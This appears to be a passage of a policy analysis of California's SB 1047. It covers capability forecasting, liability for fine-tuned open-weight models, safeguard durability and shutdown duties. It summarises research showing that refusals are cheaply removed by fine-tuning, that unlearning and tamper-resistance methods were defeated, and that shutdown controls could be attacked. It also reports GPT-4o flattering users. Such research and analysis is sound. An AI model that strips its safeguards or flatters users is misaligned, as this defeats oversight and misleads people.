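The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the bar on training in June, along with the exemption. Its staff gave no separate reason for removing the bar, but they did notice a weakness in the ban on releasing a dangerous model. The ban used the verb "refrain", which arguably meant only that a developer should try not to release the model, and the bar on training used the same verb. The committee made the ban on release a firm prohibition. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the amended version June 20.

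The final text went further and exempted training and testing from its ban on using a dangerous model. The exemption covered use solely for "training or reasonable evaluation" of that model, or for complying with the law. Developers still had to do some forecasting, because before training they had to write a protocol for taking reasonable care to avoid *producing* a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But a developer whose careful forecast turned out wrong would not have broken that rule.

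### What scale predicts

Wiener fairly summarized the research when he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a model's average performance depends predictably on the computing power used to train it, while performance on any one task rises "with less predictability".

Researchers call the predictable part a scaling law. They train many small models, measure how well each predicts text it has not seen, and fit a curve that they can extend to larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known version, based on more than 400 models:

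*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*L* is the average prediction error, *N* the number of weights, and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The first term is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became. The other two shrink as the developer adds weights and data.

DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training data. The researchers' analysis suggested that a smaller model trained on more text would do better for about the same computing power. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

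Gopher: 1.69 + 0.0521 + 0.2511 ≈ 1.993

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied test collection. Researchers at Epoch AI found in 2024 that the published constants fitted the data poorly, but the two models rank the same way under their corrected constants.

The formula cannot show what the improvement of about 3 percent in prediction error means in practice. On a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher averaged 60.0 percent and Chinchilla 67.6 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Chance may explain some of those four results, since some subjects have only about 100 questions. Still, a developer that knew Chinchilla's prediction error in advance could not have used it to work out the model's score in chemistry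 or virology.

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final average error from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted a particular ability, the success rate on a set of programming problems, from models that had used at most a thousandth. Both forecasts were close, but OpenAI reported that other abilities remained hard to predict. For example, one test asked whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

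### From average error to a dangerous ability

Small errors in a forecast matter more when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model completes each with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is *p*¹⁰. A model that gets each step right 60 percent of the time completes the task in 0.6 percent of attempts, while one that does so 90 percent of the time completes it in 35 percent. A steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a new ability appearing suddenly. If a developer can forecast *p* only to between 0.85 and 0.95, its forecast for the whole task runs from 20 to 60 percent.

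Predictions of specific abilities have worked under favourable conditions. In late 2024, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a series of small models with about 1 percent of the computing power used for two larger ones, and used the results to predict the larger models' accuracy on four multiple-choice tests to within two percentage points. But in 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found predictable improvement in only 39 percent of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

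Another approach is to extend a trend over time. In March 2025, METR published estimates of how long a software task could be, measured by how long it takes a human expert, for a model to complete it half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and stood at 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The trend implied this length nine months later:

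59 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 144 minutes

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, was 289 minutes, twice as long. METR had warned that progress might have sped up in 2024, and a doubling every four months would have given about 280 minutes. But the margin of error ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours, too wide for this one result to show which forecast was better. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks and estimated that the length had doubled roughly every four months since 2023.

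Dangerous abilities are harder to forecast than any of these. Researchers have years of results on programming and exam questions, but far fewer results on whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory. Scaling laws for training also don't account for later improvements. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have improved models a great deal by training them further in step-by-step reasoning and by giving them more computing time to answer. SB 1047's early drafts required developers to account for later modifications, so a forecast of the original training run would not have been enough.

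In some cases, a developer could still have given a reasonable answer under the March draft. If its last model had failed the easiest steps of every weapons task, and the new one would use only twice the computing power, it could have argued that training posed little risk as long as it kept the weights secure. If the last model had nearly succeeded, or the new one would use 20 times the computing power, often nobody would have known how dangerous training would be. The draft did not specify whether that much uncertainty made a risk unreasonable.

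Developers can reduce the uncertainty by testing a model during training, an option the coalition left out when it presented a choice between before and after. Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 already committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, including in the middle of a training run. Effective computing power also counts improvements in method. Under that rule, a developer moving from 10^25 to 10^26 operations with unchanged methods would stop to test at 4 × 10^25. It would have to forecast only as far as the next test, and could stop training if the results were worse than it expected.

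### Comparison with a weaker or stronger model

Developers behind the frontier could make the determination more easily, because the California Legislature's February text let them rely on a benchmark comparison with a model that already had a determination. Suppose one company trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations under safeguards, tested it and found no hazardous capability. A second company planning a similar model with half the computing power could then have made its own determination before training, so the coalition was wrong that nobody could.

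This rule assumes that a model that is worse at most things is also worse at dangerous things. That is usually true, but it is least reliable for specialised models. A model trained mainly on virology could do badly on general benchmarks and still be better at modifying a virus than a much larger general-purpose model. CalChamber and its allies pointed out in their March letter that smaller models can present greater risks than larger ones. They used this to attack the bill's computing threshold, but it was also a good argument against judging a model safe by comparing it with another. The April text added that the weaker model must not have "greater general capability", a condition the virology model would have met.

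The rule was also too strict in one respect, because it required lower scores on every relevant benchmark. Suppose there are 20 benchmarks, and a slightly weaker model has a 10 percent chance of beating the stronger one on each by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that it scores lower on all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so a developer could rarely have promised such a result before training.

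Also, if the first company's tests had missed a hazardous capability, every company that relied on its finding could have missed it too. And a developer planning a model more capable than any with a determination needed some argument other than comparison. Since GPT-6 Astra is at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, a developer planning a slightly weaker model could not treat Astra as proof that its own would be harmless.

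## Whether developers can answer for modified and misused models

A developer can test a model thoroughly and still have little control over what others do with it. They may fine-tune it into something different, or use it as released for a purpose the developer never intended. SB 1047's critics based two arguments on these facts. Jeremy Howard argued that nobody can vouch for a model that others can change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that safety depends on how people use a model, so it is not a property of the model itself. Ng adopted their argument and made much the same point as Howard about fine-tuning.

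### Howard's argument

Howard called his main premise a mathematical fact that nearly all AI researchers accept. The argument in Howard (2024), *Politicians can’t change math*, which he published on June 28, runs as follows:

- A released model is a long list of numbers, and anyone who has the list can change it.
- Changing a few of the numbers can completely change how the model behaves.
- The developer cannot stop people from making such changes.
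- Therefore no developer can give assurance that nobody will use a released model to cause harm.
- SB 1047 demanded this assurance.
- Therefore no developer could publish a model's weights and comply.

The first and third steps are true, and the second is true of many kinds of behaviour. Howard gave a good example eleven days earlier in *What policy makers need to know about AI*. The Chinese model Qwen 2 72B answered that Taiwan had never been a country and that reports of detention camps in Xinjiang were a lie. Other developers then fine-tuned the model for about 0.03 percent of its original training time. The new version described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status, and estimated that China had detained a million or more people in the camps.

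In this example, a little extra training changed what Qwen would write about the camps, which it had presumably learned about from its original training data. Teaching a model a skill that its training never covered usually takes more data and money. Howard's mathematical fact applies equally to both cases. With enough training, people could turn any model into any other of the same design, but they could do the same starting from random numbers. The relevant safety measure is therefore how much effort the released model saves them.

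A released model saves an attacker the difference between the cost of building a dangerous model from scratch and the cost of building one with the released model. If a group would need $100 million to start from scratch but only $50,000 to modify the released model, the release has removed almost all of the cost. If modifying it would cost $90 million, the release has helped much less. The final bill drew on a similar comparison. Calvin explained that the original developer would not be liable if the attacker "could have just as easily made a dangerous model from scratch" and the released model had not helped.

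Howard proposed that lawmakers regulate deployment, meaning running a system such as a chatbot, but not the release of model weights. Alternatively, they could hold developers responsible only for how people use unmodified models. Either rule would work reasonably well for a company that screens job applicants, because a regulator can find the company and inspect its system. But these rules would do little to prevent critical harms such as mass murder, which is already illegal, because someone planning it will not submit a system for inspection.

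### The fine-tuning clauses

Howard also misdescribed the bill when he wrote that developers had to vouch for a model "even if up to 25% of the weights are changed". The 25 percent figure in the California Legislature's June 5 text referred to computing power. A fine-tuned model stopped counting as a "derivative" of the original if fine-tuning it took more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. Howard had described the figure correctly on June 17.

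Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model at a tiny fraction of the original cost, so the two readings lead to very different results. The clause counted computing power, so the original developer remained responsible after such a modification. Counting weights would have ended that responsibility. Howard's mistake therefore made the bill look more lenient than it was, and the correct reading would have helped his case.

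His description was also out of date. He quoted the bill as requiring assurance that a "model has does not have a hazardous capability", which combines a word the June 5 amendments had deleted ("has") with its replacement ("does not have"). Even under the June 5 text, only developers claiming an optional exemption had to give that assurance. By June 28, further amendments had removed both that exemption and the 25 percent clause.

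Howard's underlying complaint was sounder than his account of the text. Under the June 5 version, a developer without the exemption had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent anyone from using its model "to create a derivative model that is used to cause a critical harm". A company that runs its model as a service can refuse to fine-tune it on suspicious data, but one that has published the weights has to rely on the safeguards it built in, which may fail.

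The rule for when responsibility passed to someone else changed three times:

| Version (2024) | When the person doing the fine-tuning became responsible | Share of the computing power behind a 10^26-operation model |
|---|---|---|
| February to May | Never, if the new model was built on the original | No limit |
| June 5 | Above 25 percent of the original computing power | 25% |
| June 20 and July 3 | At 3 × 10^25 operations | 30% |
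| August | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million | 30% |

The June 5 change corrected a serious fault. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the earlier version could have made anyone who released weights liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of them. The fixed limit that followed was more favorable to developers of very large models. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the limit of 3 × 10^25 is only 3 percent of the original computing power.

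Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose the fixed limit but recognised that changing a model takes far less computing power. They cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI's advice to customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. Those examples amount to roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the training data. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples will not teach a model virology, but it may change how the model responds to a virologist's questions. The staff's solution was to let a state agency adjust the limit from 2027.

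Under the final bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model past both August limits became the developer of a new covered model. Below the limits, the original developer remained responsible, according to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. Calvin added that each person had to reach the limits alone, so a small company would not take on duties because of others' earlier fine-tuning.

The California Legislature's final wording does not quite support Mowshowitz's reading. It defines a derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Taken literally, this means a copy fine-tuned for $500 is not a derivative. Mowshowitz had cited estimates that 10^26 operations would cost between $70 million and $110 million in 2024, so 3 × 10^25 would cost between $21 million and $33 million. The original developer would then have answered for fine-tuning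 that cost more than $10 million, up to a limit of roughly $21 million to $33 million, but not for the cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, gave a third reading, in which fine-tuned derivatives had to use *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations.

Legislators almost certainly intended neither result, and a court might have corrected the wording by looking at the bill's purpose. The gap would also have mattered less than it seems, because the bill separately required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, which it defined to include removing safeguards. A prosecutor could also have argued that the original model had itself materially enabled the harm. Still, the clause that open-weight developers most needed to understand was unclear in the text that reached the governor.

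### Safety as a property of use

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies even if nobody changes the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they reason in roughly these steps:

- Whether a piece of work is harmful depends on who will use it and for what.
- A model knows only what its user chooses to reveal.
- Therefore it often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one.
- To prevent misuse, it would have to refuse the harmless requests too.
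- Therefore developers cannot make a model safe by itself, and most defences against misuse belong elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A criminal asks a model for a polite email warning that a deadline is close and that the reader should open the attached form. Marketing departments and school offices send emails like this every day. The harmful part is the attachment, which the criminal never shows to the model. A model could avoid helping only by refusing to write such emails for anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work just as well when a person wrote the message.

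The argument is convincing for phishing. Criminals can already write phishing emails, so the model helps them write faster and better rather than giving them a new ability. The emails also have to pass through an email system, where someone other than the developer can stop them.

Ng extended the reasoning to SB 1047 in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter to his readers after the Senate passed the bill in May. A manufacturer can put the same electric motor in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If a law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, Ng argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. He concluded that legislators should regulate blenders and bombs but not motors. Howard similarly compared models to web browsers, calculators and word processors in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, his submission to the bill's authors.

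Weapons are a harder case for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that instructions for making pathogens are already on the internet, and that the difficulty lies in obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. But suppose a group already has the money, the laboratory and the written instructions, and lacks only practical skill. Its experiments keep failing, and no expert will help. If a model can diagnose the fault from a description, the group can continue; otherwise it may give up. The people, their intentions and their surroundings are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the model.

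In this example the danger depends on the model as well as on its use. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that a refusal is a poor defence, because the group's question looks like any student's. But a developer can test whether its model has the skill, and then restrict who uses the model, leave the relevant material out of training, or not publish the weights. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from that summer's chatbots. This suggests that it was reasonable in 2024 to doubt that models were capable of such help, but models have improved since.

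Ng's motor also differs from a model because its buyer cannot get advice from it on how to build the bomb. Governments do control some motor parts. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, lists certain parts for the high-speed motors that drive uranium centrifuges. Ng could reply that these parts are specialised, while a frontier model, like most motors, has a vast number of legitimate uses. That is a good reply, but it makes the dispute a matter of degree. Legislators would have to weigh how much a component contributes to its worst uses against how much a restriction would burden everyone else.

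Narayanan and Kapoor stated their conclusion more cautiously than Ng. They made exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also wanted testers to look for new abilities that would help attackers, so that others could prepare defences. SB 1047's capability tests had a similar purpose. Ng wrote without these exceptions that safety is "a property of applications, not a property of technologies". In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Cullen O'Keefe argued that some protections work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

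### Possible harm and added risk

Both arguments succeed against a law that requires developers to make harm impossible, but the bill never required that. Ng described it as if it did, writing that it was "practically impossible for any AI builder to ensure" that nobody would use a model to cause such harm. From late June, the bill's test was whether a model posed an *unreasonable risk*. A developer can know that someone could misuse its model and still judge that publishing it would add little danger.

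Narayanan and Kapoor proposed making that judgment by measuring *marginal risk*, which is the risk after a model's release minus the risk from the models and other tools that already exist. With a larger group of researchers, they had applied the method to open models and found a low marginal risk from automated searches for security flaws, but a substantial one from fake sexual images of real people. The finding about security flaws described the models of early 2024 and would need rechecking for those of 2026. But their work shows that researchers who thought it impossible to make a model misuse-proof could still assess the risk of releasing it.

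The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A new open-weight model may be no better at hacking than a closed model already on sale. But the company behind the closed model can monitor its customers, while nobody monitors people who run a model on their own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this a notable advantage of closed models. An analyst who can review hundreds of an account's requests can detect misuse much more easily than a model that has to judge one request at a time. The same ability may therefore pose a reasonable risk in a monitored service and an unreasonable one in published weights.

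Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose each new open-weight model makes an attack 10 percent more likely to succeed than the previous one did. Every developer could call its own contribution minor, but after ten releases the chance of success would be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) what it was at the start. The final bill addressed part of this problem. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find outside covered models, so a developer could not have claimed the exclusion by pointing out that a rival's covered model gave the same instructions.

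### Why refusals are easy to remove

Developers teach a model to refuse certain requests near the end of training, after it has learned a great deal of chemistry, biology and programming. Refusal training is short by comparison and leaves most of what the model has learned in place. Further training can therefore reverse the refusals without reteaching the model those subjects.

In 2023, before Wiener introduced the bill, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undermine GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less, so a customer could do some of the damage by accident. OpenAI could respond by screening customers' data and testing the fine-tuned models, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such opportunity.

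Ng was therefore essentially right in 2024 that there was "no known defense" against people who fine-tune an open model to remove its refusals. He was also right that people regularly found jailbreaks for closed models, but a company can often block a jailbreak after someone reports it.

Some models can be misused without modification. In 2026, US and British government institutes tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST, the American standards agency, reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to exploit security flaws or carry out attacks during the tests. K3 was held back more by its limited skill, completing an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated break-in to a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

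### Testing a deliberately harmful version

A developer that can't prevent others from fine-tuning its model can still fine-tune the model before release to see how dangerous it becomes. Early drafts of SB 1047 required developers to account for such modifications.

OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it at biological threats and hacking, gave it tools suited to each, and compared this harmful version with other models.

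The harmful version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tasks but did not advance much beyond those models. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the weights. Three groups of outside experts had reviewed OpenAI's method, and the company adopted many of their suggestions.

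This is strong evidence against the claim that a developer can know nothing about a model after others have modified it. Howard was right that OpenAI could not see or stop each change, but the company could estimate how much a skilled attacker would gain. The estimate's weakness is that OpenAI tested with 2025 methods, and the weights will remain available to people with better ones. A company could allow for this by leaving a wide margin between the test result and the level it considers dangerous. The February bill had required a margin of safety for similar reasons.

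The test helps a developer less if the result is bad. A company running a closed model can add filters, limit access and watch for misuse, but one that wants to publish weights has to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. Wiener had promised that open-source developers could comply with SB 1047, which was plausible for a model like gpt-oss. For a model that became seriously dangerous after cheap fine-tuning, compliance might have meant not releasing it, as Howard predicted for every open model above the bill's threshold.

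### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Researchers have also tried to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning. In 2022, Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", which were meant to be easy to adapt to approved tasks but little better than an untrained model as a starting point for a harmful task. They demonstrated the idea on a small language model.

Work on larger models followed while the legislature was debating SB 1047. In May 2024, Domenic Rosati and colleagues published a method meant to scramble a model's internal representations of harmful material. In August, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues described a method that trained a model against simulated attackers so that real ones would make little progress. They reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Some of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation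 was sponsoring the bill.

In December, Qi and another group of colleagues retested both methods and found them much weaker than originally reported. Small changes in how the researchers ran an attack were sometimes enough to defeat the safeguards. A defence can look durable because its inventors tried too few attacks. Developers face the same difficulty in showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

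Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, had similar problems. In March 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues used one such method to lower models' scores on questions about biological weapons and hacking nearly to the level of guessing. Later that year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues reported that a small amount of further training recovered most of the lost ability, so the method had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it. A developer would have been wrong in 2024 to promise lasting safeguards based on any of these methods.

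### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the data before training, since a model can't reveal what it has never learned. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they filtered out documents related to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing power needed for training.

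The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the earlier methods. Filtering therefore raised *C* in the earlier formula, because an attacker would have had to find the missing material and pay for a substantial amount of training, whereas removing a refusal takes almost no training.

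A filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it, so filtering protects least against attackers who already have good documents. The models tested were small, and the tests mostly measured knowledge rather than practical help. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the other biology it learned. Filtering is also poorly suited to harms such as fraud or harassment, which need no rare knowledge.

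Even this defence was tested against far less fine-tuning than SB 1047 would have covered. The 300 million tokens were about 0.05 percent of the models' original training data. Under the bill, a developer stayed responsible for fine-tuning that used up to 25 or 30 percent of the computing power needed to train a model at the threshold, proportionally about 500 times as much. Nobody has shown that a safeguard can survive that. But an attacker who could pay for so much training would have tens of millions of dollars and might not need the released model.

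Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of a model's training than biology knowledge, because finding a security flaw draws on the same skills as fixing one. Moonshot tried to filter it in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes as the company's most capable open-weight model. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and from its reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and hoped to preserve the model's general programming ability.

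Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the effect on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws:

| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over its predecessor, so the removal only slowed the growth of the ability. One reason may be that the removal came late. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the beginning.

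Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push the absolute limit of hacking ability further, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). This is a marginal-risk standard, and a lenient one if the limit includes closed models whose owners can monitor their users. K3.1 Pro was a large step up from Moonshot's previous open-weight model, and the company said it would publish the weights by November 4. The model's scores are for the released version, and a cautious developer would also want to know how much fine-tuning would restore the other 9.5 points.

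## Shutting down and tracking a model after release

If someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro to restore its hacking skills, its developer, Moonshot, cannot switch that copy off. Every version of SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model, and opponents objected that no developer can do this to copies it does not hold. They also objected to the duty to report safety incidents, which they thought would force developers to monitor every use of a model. Both objections depend on which copies the bill covered. Legislators rewrote the definition of a full shutdown three times.

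### Which copies the duty covered

The California Legislature's February text defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", and it defined a person as any individual or organisation. Read literally, the clause required a developer to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's computer. The text did not limit the requirement to computers belonging to whoever was carrying out the shutdown, though the drafters may have meant it to.

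The duty lasted until the developer made a positive safety determination. A developer that could rule out a hazardous capability could therefore publish a model's weights without any way to recall them. On a literal reading, a developer that could not rule one out had to keep the weights private.

No developer could have met the literal shutdown requirement for a model with published weights, and none could today. The weights contain no program that could receive an order to stop. A developer can add a remote check to the software it supplies with the weights, but users can run them with other software. It could instead encrypt the weights and give the key only to approved computers, but that would defeat the purpose of publishing them, which is to let people freely copy and change the model.

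CalChamber was therefore right in April that the duty impeded open releases, at least for models without a determination. But it overstated the requirement when it wrote that developers had to build the shutdown capability "into their models", because the bill did not specify a method.

The June 5 text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), narrowed the definition to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, a large group of linked machines in a data centre. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. This describes an open licence, which anyone may accept. MultiState presented the change as a response to open-source developers' worry that only closed models could comply. CalChamber still called the exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". It had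 some reason to, because subscribers to a paid service do not usually negotiate its terms either, and a lawyer might have argued that the exclusion covered them too.

Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the whole definition. Its staff wanted developers to be able to build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, and wanted to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control.

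| Version (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop | Copies in other people's hands |
|---|---|---|
| February to May | The model and all copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Included, read literally |
| June 5 | The same, on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator | Excluded if openly licensed |
| June 20 and July 3 | Training; "a covered model"; derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Excluded, though the wording left room for doubt |
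| Final text | Training; a covered model and derivatives, both "controlled by a developer" | Excluded |

### The letters of August 2024

On July 1, Wiener told Andreessen Horowitz that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control. The firm's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), dated August 2, replied that this was inaccurate because the duty applied to every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not", and the requirement of developer control applied only to derivatives.

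On August 7, Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, described "kill switches" that would let developers turn off their systems "at any time". Wiener (2024) replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that the bill was "clear" that the shutdown duty ended once a model had left the developer's possession, for example after an open release.

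The July 3 version of the bill was current throughout this exchange. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists no amendment between then and August 19. The July 3 definition evidently still had the committee's three parts, because Andreessen Horowitz described it that way and Lacourt summarised the bill in the same terms.

Andreessen Horowitz was right that the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, not to "a covered model". But the firm overlooked the definition of a derivative, which included "an unmodified copy of a covered model". A downloaded model is such a copy, so the developer had to be able to shut it down only if the developer controlled it.

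This reading matches what the committee intended. Its staff assured open-source users that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". But the reading depends on distinguishing the original model from its copies, which is odd because their files contain the same numbers.

Wiener was therefore right about the bill's effect but wrong to call the bill clear. He also used possession as the test, when the bill referred to control. A model on rented servers is in the cloud company's possession, but the developer may still control it. A developer that published its model's weights would still have needed to be able to shut down the copies it ran itself.

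Lofgren was right about models that developers host, because the bill set no limits on when a developer could use its shutdown capability. It only required the safety protocol to describe the conditions for a shutdown. But she raised this in a passage about open-source models, and her point did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded.

Andreessen Horowitz had found a drafting fault, and legislators corrected it within the month. The August amendments added "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model" and changed the definition of a full shutdown from stopping "any" of the three items to stopping "all" of them.

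A separate duty could still have applied to some downloaded copies. The California Legislature's final text required cluster operators to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. The smallest cluster under the bill could perform 10^20 operations per second, so it would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days at full speed, to perform 10^26 operations. Most people who run a downloaded model need far less computing power, and those who use their own machines have no cloud operator to shut them down.

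### Stopping a hosted model

A developer that hosts its model can comply, though it takes more than one action. To stop training, engineers end the job on the training computers, and the developer also has to prevent anyone from running saved copies of the unfinished model. To withdraw a released model, the developer stops sending it requests and shuts down the servers that run it. If the model has been working as an agent, this stops it from making further decisions but does not stop programs it has already started on other computers.

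Shutting down a model is more complicated when cloud partners also sell access to it, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic's models and Microsoft does with OpenAI's. Whether the developer controls the copies its partners offer depends on its contracts and on who operates the servers. A careful developer would secure the right to have those copies stopped, and rehearse the shutdown, in advance.

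A shutdown does not affect stolen copies of a model's weights. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers access to its first LLaMA models, and about a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating. The bill's final definition of a shutdown did not require developers to stop stolen copies, which they no longer control. The bill dealt with theft by requiring cybersecurity protections before training began.

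OpenAI showed in April 2025 how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. On Friday, April 25, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. Users found that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. By the company's account, the replacement took about 24 hours because engineers were trying to keep the service stable. An emergency shutdown could presumably be faster if the developer accepted some disruption. But OpenAI could switch its users to an older version, while a developer that had to withdraw every version would have no replacement to offer.

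Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, its model for scientific writing, in November 2022 after three days of complaints about false but convincing text. The model's weights, which Meta had also published, stayed available.

Lofgren worried mainly about the businesses that depend on a model. She wrote that "no entrepreneur would want to build a product" on a system that its developer could shut down. But OpenAI had reported in November 2023 that about two million developers were using its API, even though it could already cut off any of them. Her argument is stronger for companies that choose open-weight models to avoid this dependence, but the bill did not require anyone to be able to shut down those companies' copies.

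Andreessen Horowitz raised a different danger, that businesses might suddenly lose access to a model because the Attorney General had obtained a shutdown order. The final text no longer listed shutdown and deletion among the remedies, but it still allowed injunctions, which a court could have used for the same purpose. It also required developers to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when shutting down a model. A hospital or power company might rely on the model, and stopping it abruptly could hurt people.

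### Attacks on the shutdown controls

Andreessen Horowitz also warned that criminals could exploit a kill switch "as easily as regulators", and compared it to a backdoor in encryption. The comparison is weak for a hosted model. An encryption backdoor lets an intruder read private messages. An intruder who takes over a shutdown control can interrupt the service, which is serious, but does not necessarily gain access to the weights or customers' data. The company running the servers can also turn them off whether or not a law requires a kill switch.

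The comparison would fit a switch built into downloaded copies much better, because attackers could study it for as long as they liked, and a single discovery might let them disable thousands of systems. After June 5, the bill gave developers no reason to build such a switch.

The firm also claimed that every model would need a shutdown switch, because a developer could not know before training whether the bill would cover its model. But developers plan their computing budgets in advance, and the bill let them reasonably assess the cost at the start of training. Only a developer close to the threshold would have had real doubt about whether its model was covered.

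Central controls are a risk even without an attacker. On July 19, 2024, two weeks before the firm's letter, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

A developer can reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve a shutdown. Suppose ten employees can each order one, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking over any given employee's account. If one approval is enough, the attacker's chance of success is

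1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If the system requires two approvals, the attacker needs at least two accounts:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.4%

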